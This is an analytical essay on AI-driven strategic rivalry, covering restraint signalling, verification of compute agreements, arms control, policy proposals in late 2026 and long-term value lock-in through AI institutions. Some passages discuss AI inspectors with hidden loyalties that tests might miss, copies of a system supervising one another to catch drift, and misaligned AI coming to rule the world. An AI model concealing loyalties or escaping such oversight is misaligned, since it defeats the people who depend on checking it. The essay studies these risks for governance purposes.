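No single signal is likely to be enough if B is certain that A will soon be dominant and hostile, but B will probably have doubts. Suppose B sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then use it against B. The combined chance is 24 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which B would attack in the earlier example. If A's signals lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 18 per cent and B would hold back, even though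 it still thought A would probably abuse its power if it got the chance. Restraint is therefore more practical than the worst case suggests, though A would need some idea of how close B was to attacking.

A signal can also backfire. If A published strict new rules for AI-designed weapons, B might conclude that A was about to have some.

### Removing the option of attack

A could try to make an attack on B impossible or nearly impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against another country. For example, developers could write the UN Charter's protection of sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave.

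A modest version of this would be a useful signal even if A could get around it. A full guarantee would be much harder. Training a model to refuse is unreliable and easy to undo. B would have to check the models it knew about and be sure that A had no secret ones. Even a model that never did weapons research could make discoveries in physics or biology that people then turned into weapons.

A model that respected B's sovereignty might help build a successor that didn't. A could design each system to help only with successors that had the same guarantee. But this would make it harder for developers to correct mistakes in a system's goals, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

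Guarantees could also apply to weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A would have an incentive to fake an attack so that its own shields could fire, and B would have an incentive to hide a real attack from them. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over B's territory, may be harder to cheat because the missile has to detect only its location, not who started the war. Either kind of weapon would reassure B only if it made up a large part of A's arsenal and B could check that A wasn't building ordinary weapons to replace it.

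Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but those locks protect a state from its own officers. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control over its forces today, and they don't claim that it should.

### What could inspectors check?

An agreement could limit AI chips, data centres or electricity, all of which inspectors can count or measure. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find. Satellite images can show large data centres.

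Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. IFP, an American think tank, describes several methods designed to show this without exposing company or military secrets. Meters on a data centre's power supply could show roughly what type of work the chips were doing. Secure features inside the chips could confirm particular facts about their use. An automated system could also rerun a small sample of the computing jobs to check whether the results matched what the operator had declared.

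Random sampling detects large violations more reliably than small ones. If inspectors reran a random 1 per cent of jobs, a single forbidden job would go undetected 99 per cent of the time, but the chance of 300 forbidden jobs all being missed is about 5 per cent. A training run that needed many jobs would therefore be hard to hide in a data centre that inspectors could access.

None of these methods would find an undeclared data centre. To find one, governments would need satellites, infrared sensors, spies and records of chip sales. The United States prepared for a similar problem in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a partial ban on nuclear tests.

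Even a good verification system would miss some things. Inspectors can't count improvements in algorithms, which let a country do more with the same chips. If software became twice as efficient every year, a country that kept to a fixed limit on computing power could do eight times as much after three years. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a power meter whether a general-purpose model was planning logistics for a supermarket or for an invasion.

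IFP judges that none of the new methods is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them. Until the methods improve, an international agreement to slow AI would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of whole data centres. IFP suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would test the methods better than a demonstration by their inventors, who have no reason to break their own system.

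### Where arms control works worst

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine them very closely to tell them apart. But AI also runs through the whole economy and much of the armed forces, so inspectors who examined a rival's software thoroughly enough to find a hidden weapon could also find trade secrets and weaknesses to attack.

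By contrast, an inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would not work for general-purpose models.

Vaynman and Volpe consider the security risks of openness "insurmountable" for AI, whatever the political conditions. That may be too pessimistic. The methods IFP describes are meant to verify a narrow fact, such as whether a data centre is running a large training job, without revealing anything else. If they work, two rivals could agree to limit large training runs. But Vaynman and Volpe's argument still applies to any limit on military use, since the same trained model can do civilian and military work.

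Their own proposal is to keep military AI recognisable. Governments did this with rockets, though not on purpose. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so the two were easy to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make similar choices deliberately. Members could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, use special chips or run on isolated networks. They would audit each other and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could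 have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark would identify the systems of an army that followed the rules, but an army that cheated would leave it out. The cartel would then need to audit apparently civilian systems, which would again risk exposing secrets. The cartel could also protect its members from new competitors, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge some forms of AI governance could.

They also assume that the first country to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage, and that nobody could keep a secret lead for long. If either assumption were wrong, the reward for cheating might be so great that no country would sign the agreement. The cartel would therefore work much better in a gradual contest between near-equals than in an intelligence explosion.

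### One agreement that lasted and one that didn't

Vaynman and Volpe take their model from nuclear non-proliferation, a system that benefited its members and penalized outsiders who ignored its rules. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still only nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is one reason, along with American promises to defend allies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States, Russia and France, reinforced the treaty by restricting nuclear exports. India, which had tested a bomb outside the treaty, could not buy sensitive technology from members until it won an exemption in 2008.

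The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last, despite strong inspections. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States nevertheless left the deal in 2018 under a new president. Iran then exceeded the limits, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

The Iran nuclear deal included an automatic penalty, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for AI. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, however, faced no equivalent penalty if it withdrew. In an AI agreement, the stronger state is the one most likely to break its promise, so a penalty that applies only to the weaker state would not address the main danger.

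### AI as inspector, negotiator and enforcer

AI could help rivals inspect each other without exposing their secrets. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine B's confidential records, report only whether B had kept the agreement, and then wipe its memory, which a human inspector couldn't do. But if A had built the inspector, B would worry that it would leak its secrets to A, and if B had built it, A would worry that it would overlook cheating. They could build it together and let each side test it for hidden loyalties, though today's tests might miss a well-hidden one. B could also use its own AI to forge the records.

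In negotiations, AI could search for terms that suit both sides and check a draft for loopholes before anyone signed. But a system that could work out the least one side would accept would also help the other side to offer no more than that. AI may be less useful for judging whether a rival is about to attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they have so many causes and there are so few past cases.

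Better ways of making promises could also make coercion easier. If A can bind itself reliably, B can threaten A until A commits to something unreasonable. Patell and Guest recommend developing tools that are designed for narrow promises, such as respecting sovereignty, and would be harder to use for other demands.

AI could also carry out penalties. A might agree that if sensors detected a first strike by its forces, a switch would automatically cut the power to its military data centres. B would not have to rely on A's government to punish itself. But B could fake the evidence and switch off A's defences just before attacking. The switch could also be triggered by mistake. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18 per cent. An override would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it would also let A escape the penalty.

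### Proposals in late 2026

Most current American proposals try to restrain companies, not foreign governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Under his plan, described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law restricts such cooperation. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment.

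At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. The government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A rule that binds every American company would make cautious companies much less afraid of losing to domestic rivals.

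The proposal does less to address China. In September Amodei wanted democracies to keep their "AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they would have time to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. But a growing American lead could frighten China into racing harder or attacking.

Some critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example still encourages others to race towards superintelligence. A law passed by Congress would answer part of Karpf's objection. But a government that can block any model could also favour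 its political allies, so the law would need to let courts or legislators overrule officials.

Congress also has several proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which may do little about models that companies use only internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, slightly longer than the intelligence explosion lasts in Chan and colleagues' illustrative scenario.

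Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. A ban would end legal development of it in the United States, but foreign governments would still need a reason to stop their own projects.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement between governments called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over a pact among democracies. However, unless the checks come with penalties, only the risk to their reputations would hold governments to the compact.

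The United States and China already have a dialogue on AI. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid progress and to prepare verification methods. An agreement to slow down looks unlikely for now. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call and that China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

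The two governments could start with the narrower steps Mazarr proposes. Each would formally promise not to attack the other's AI programme, and they would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but neither would have to slow its AI development to make them.

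RAND's AGI Rideout strategy needs no agreement between rivals. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces as they evolve. Their goal is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win or slow it. Unlike the protective measures, some of the new military capabilities might alarm rivals if the United States could also use them to attack.

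| Proposal | Failure it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | American companies cutting corners to beat each other | The race with China, and misuse of the government's power to block models |
| The three regulatory proposals in Congress | Release of dangerous models and, in the SAFE AI Act, overly rapid progress | Foreign developers, and whatever happens before the rules start |
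| The Casar–Sanders ban | American development of superintelligence | Foreign and secret projects |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control, and too little sharing of information | Governments that sign and then cheat |
| US–China dialogue | Misunderstandings, and the lack of any agreed way to check a deal | Distrust about what either side would do with a decisive lead |
| AGI Rideout | Preventive attack and military surprise | Racing, loss of control and coups |

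Domestic and international measures could support each other. China has little reason to believe that the United States will slow down while American law lets every company go as fast as it likes. Evaluators inside American companies could also build the records and experience that a later agreement would need. But verification takes years to develop, and a crisis could arrive in weeks. If governments don't start developing it until they want a deal, they may have to choose between shutting down data centres and taking each other's word.

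## How could a war or a seizure of power shape the far future?

Suppose the means of checking an agreement come too late, and state A defeats state B in a war. Or suppose a faction in A uses loyal robots to overthrow the government. Either event would matter enormously to the people who lived through it, but it might matter much less in 10,000 years, because most conquerors and dictators have left behind far less than they intended.

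### Large events and lasting ones

Nazi Germany started a war that killed tens of millions of people, but its "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

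*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites both cases as signs that some authoritarian leaders wanted lasting influence. It also gives several reasons why past regimes didn't last. Foreign powers conquered some, as Spain conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Others changed when a leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. New technology can also spread new values, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. And many governments have fallen to coups or revolutions, often because their own soldiers joined in or stood aside.

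A lasting regime may still make only a short-lived difference. If a coup brings in a government that would have taken power 30 years later anyway, the coup changes only 30 years of history, even if the government lasts a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney therefore asks, for any attempt to change the far future, how long the new state of affairs would last and how long the alternative would have lasted.

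### How long would a regime last?

A regime that has the same chance, h, of falling each year lasts 1/h years on average. If h drops from 2 per cent to 0.001 per cent, the average rises from 50 years to 100,000.

| Yearly chance that the regime falls (h) | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
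| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

These values of h are assumptions, because no regime run by AI exists to measure. Suppose the 2 per cent comes in equal parts from foreign rivals, leaders' deaths, new technology and rebellion. Removing three of the four would raise the average duration only from 50 to 200 years, so AI would have to almost eliminate all four for a regime to last 100,000 years. Ageing alone may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

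A government can use each period in power to reduce its risk of losing power in the next. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade and halves the risk in each decade after that. It would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a decade, the government would almost certainly fall eventually, after about a century on average. The first few decades could therefore determine whether a government rules permanently, even if its leaders had no means of doing so when they started.

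### Storing a set of values

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but it doesn't require superintelligence. The first of its three steps is to record the goal in enough detail.

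Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their texts unchanged, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. But we can't ask the Bible's writers what they would think about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store an AI that had studied its founders' views and discussed many difficult cases with them. If scientists learned to make detailed computer copies of human brains, the institution could even store copies of the founders' brains.

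Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single copy would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving unchanged for a billion years. If the institution kept three copies and reset them every day to the majority value, two would have to flip on the same day to cause an error. The chance of that happening even once in a billion years is about 1 in 4 billion.

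This assumes that someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware and that errors happen independently. A fire could destroy all three copies at once, so the institution would also need copies in distant places. Then only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could erase its values.

### Carrying them out

The second step is to build AI systems that keep acting on the stored values. That requires solving alignment, which nobody has done yet. But Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow, expensive methods to check them, because it could stop anyone else from deploying faster systems. It might also accept AI systems that shared its values only approximately, if the alternative was handing power to future generations who might share them even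 less.

Even with perfect storage, an AI system's goals could change as it learns about the world, which it must do to be useful. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested version. For an important decision, it could give several fresh copies of the original the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. Copies that knew less could supervise those that knew more and report any that seemed to have abandoned a basic rule. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

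Voting removes random errors but not shared ones. If an argument misled every copy in the same way, they would all vote for the same mistake. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, ban philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether. Its values could survive even if they made no sense on reflection. These measures might make the institution more durable, but they would also keep it from discovering that it was wrong.

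### Resisting disruption

Finally, the institution has to survive anything that might destroy it. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, much like Bostrom's singleton. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will destroy human civilisation this century. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power.

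People would be a greater threat, but the institution wouldn't need their labour and could assign a loyal AI system to watch each of them. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, by the paper's rough estimate. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average output per person. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the annual cost below $900.

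Such close surveillance may be unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control. It could even let people criticise it freely, since critics couldn't win over its AI soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a very centralised world.

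They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. But they say much less about whether anyone would build one.

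### Would anyone want to?

Forethought is more willing to estimate how likely lasting outcomes are. In its essay, it prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because a future can depend on early events even if it keeps changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the far future could still differ greatly depending on which country had won.

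The essay describes several mechanisms besides AI institutions that could make an existing order last. Leaders could live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself. A regime could also design new people or AI systems to support it, and might then need no surveillance. People might also alter their own minds, as when a believer chooses to make doubt impossible. And once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the existing order.

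Rulers might use these methods out of self-interest, even without a grand ideology. If they could live for thousands of years, they would have a reason to protect their power for that long. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up events so much that leaders would see many upheavals in a normal lifetime. Leaders might build stable institutions just to survive these upheavals, and then find that making the institutions last much longer takes little extra effort.

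Forethought thinks AGI is likely this century and will more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. It expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. For someone who today thinks a very good and a very bad future are equally likely, that would be like learning enough by 2100 to put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. Forethought attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The estimate is a personal judgement and isn't derived from a model or data.

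### Four paths

A war could destroy the cities and data centres of both A and B without producing a winner. If enough people survived, they would probably recover much of today's science, because libraries and computers worldwide hold copies of it. Without AI institutions to preserve them, both political systems would still face the dangers of rebellion, succession and conquest. The survivors would eventually have to decide again whether to build AGI, and a country that had stayed out of the war might then be in the lead. The war's most lasting effect could be to change who built AGI first.

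Extinction is different because people couldn't recover from it. But Forethought thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth ended, it puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space at about 50 per cent. In the long run, human extinction might therefore affect who lives in this part of space more than whether anyone does.

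If A wins outright, or a small group seizes A and then the world, the winner's values could persist, because the winner would have no foreign rivals and AI could deal with rebellion and succession. Forethought worries about who tends to win such contests, since people who seek absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator could also avoid ever hearing a serious argument against their own views. The winner might still share power or have a change of heart, but the future would depend heavily on whether one person or government did so.

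A and B might instead avoid a war, or end one, by dividing the world between them. AI systems that both sides had checked could enforce the treaty, and each side could preserve its own constitution at home. The division would persist if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought suggests that defence could have this advantage in space, if no one could conquer a star system that someone else had already settled. If groups could claim stars first come, first served, those with the most power at the start might keep their share indefinitely. Such a division could become possible soon after an intelligence explosion. By the essay's estimate, the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

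An unfair division could last as long as a fair one. If A had twice B's share when the two sides signed a settlement, it might still have twice as much a million years later. Each side could also freeze its own values, so a peaceful settlement could make two bad governments permanent instead of one.

On the last path, nobody wins, and the rivals never agree. Regimes would come and go, but the pressure to compete would remain, and values that helped groups compete could spread at the expense of other values. AI might weaken this effect. If every group could build equally capable systems whatever its values, a group that cared about art or religion would fight and trade as well as one that cared only about growth.

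Permanent competition could easily turn into one of the other paths. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one side would win or that all sides would reach a stable agreement, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that civilisation will probably stabilise at least some of its features eventually. Competition could last forever if many independent groups settled parts of space so distant that nobody could ever bring them all under one government.

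### Doubts about perfect preservation

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that living for ever is not enough to keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it, and old programs stop working as everything around them changes.

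Unlike a company, an AI system can be reset to its original state, which answers part of this objection. But the restored system would still have to understand a world its makers had never seen. Suppose a constitution protects "persons", and 5,000 years later its guardian has to decide whether that includes a merged group of digital minds. The original text might not settle the question, and different copies of the guardian could reasonably disagree. An institution may therefore preserve simple rules, such as a ban on a particular weapon, better than complicated ideals, unless it also stops the world from changing.

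*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rely on fear and can't threaten or punish a machine into obedience. AI would also leave them with many unemployed and angry citizens. These are serious problems for a regime with badly aligned AI, but a regime with reliable AI soldiers would have less to fear from angry citizens than past governments did. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, and its rule could also last for a very long time.

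### Would competition return?

Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI system improving extremely quickly, which he considers unlikely. An intelligence explosion would make it easier for one power to dominate, but the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't require such an explosion. Most of the world's powers could agree to set up a lasting institution, as states have done with weaker ones.

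Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could upset an otherwise stable order, so neither side can claim that such an order would last for ever. But a bad government that lasted for a billion years would do immense harm, and Hanson's objection gives no reason to expect serious competition in the next million years.

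History seems to support Hanson's general doubt, since no past order has proved permanent. Forethought replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. If AI removes the causes of past change, then that change is weak evidence that change will continue forever. Past change also gives little reason to think that change will end soon.

### Can anyone predict effects so far away?

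An event could have lasting effects that nobody can foresee. Tarsney examines this problem for longtermism, the view that the far future should largely determine what we do now. Experts' political and economic forecasts are often poor, and they become less accurate as they look further ahead. Tarsney models the chance that later events will cancel out whatever we achieve. For instance, a reform might save civilisation from one disaster, but another might destroy it 2,000 years later. He finds that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

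In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we can't justifiably believe that anything we do now will have more than a negligible positive influence a billion years from now. If people establish good values, and the chance of losing them is only 1 per cent every million years, the chance that those values survive for a billion years is about 0.004 per cent.

Schwitzgebel also shows how easily such calculations can support absurd conclusions. Suppose humanity has a 2 per cent chance of extinction each century, and so a 13.3 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. If a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but frightened the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9 per cent a century, humanity's chance of surviving for 10,000 years would rise to 14.0 per cent. He uses the example to show how little evidence supports any of these numbers, including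 those used to support more sensible policies.

The best reply to the first calculation is that the risk may not stay constant. If an institution kept making itself safer, as in the example of the world government, its values might survive indefinitely. But nobody has evidence that the risk would keep falling. It is also easier to predict that a world dictatorship would be bad for the next few centuries than to predict its effects in a billion years. Schwitzgebel supports thinking about the next several hundred years. A dictatorship could do enough harm in that time to justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, whether or not its effects would last forever.

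### Could some lock-in be good?

Many people would like some things to last, and Finnveden and colleagues give the examples of basic human rights, democratic decisions and a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Some stability might also be needed to prevent a worse kind, since a free society that never protected itself could eventually lose its freedom permanently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The AI systems guarding it would stop a coup but carry out the result of an election.

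It is hard to know which principles deserve this protection. The US Constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. If AI had enforced the rule without an end date, later generations could not have corrected it. Forethought similarly warns that if moral progress depends partly on young people who don't share their parents' assumptions, parents who design their children to hold chosen values could end it.

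In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia" instead of a particular ideal society. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, people with different moral views can flourish, and many futures remain possible. Hanson's review is sceptical of this general approach. A central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects could itself lock in values, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks.

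To reduce the danger, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about who may own resources in space. The LessWrong version of *How to make the future better* cites Intelsat as an example, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

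An end date works only if members can still enforce it. The countries in Intelsat kept their own armies and could have left. If a world government controlled all the AI soldiers and data centres, it could ignore a vote to dissolve it. Members would need to keep enough independent power to force it to dissolve, and they could also use some of that power to fight each other.
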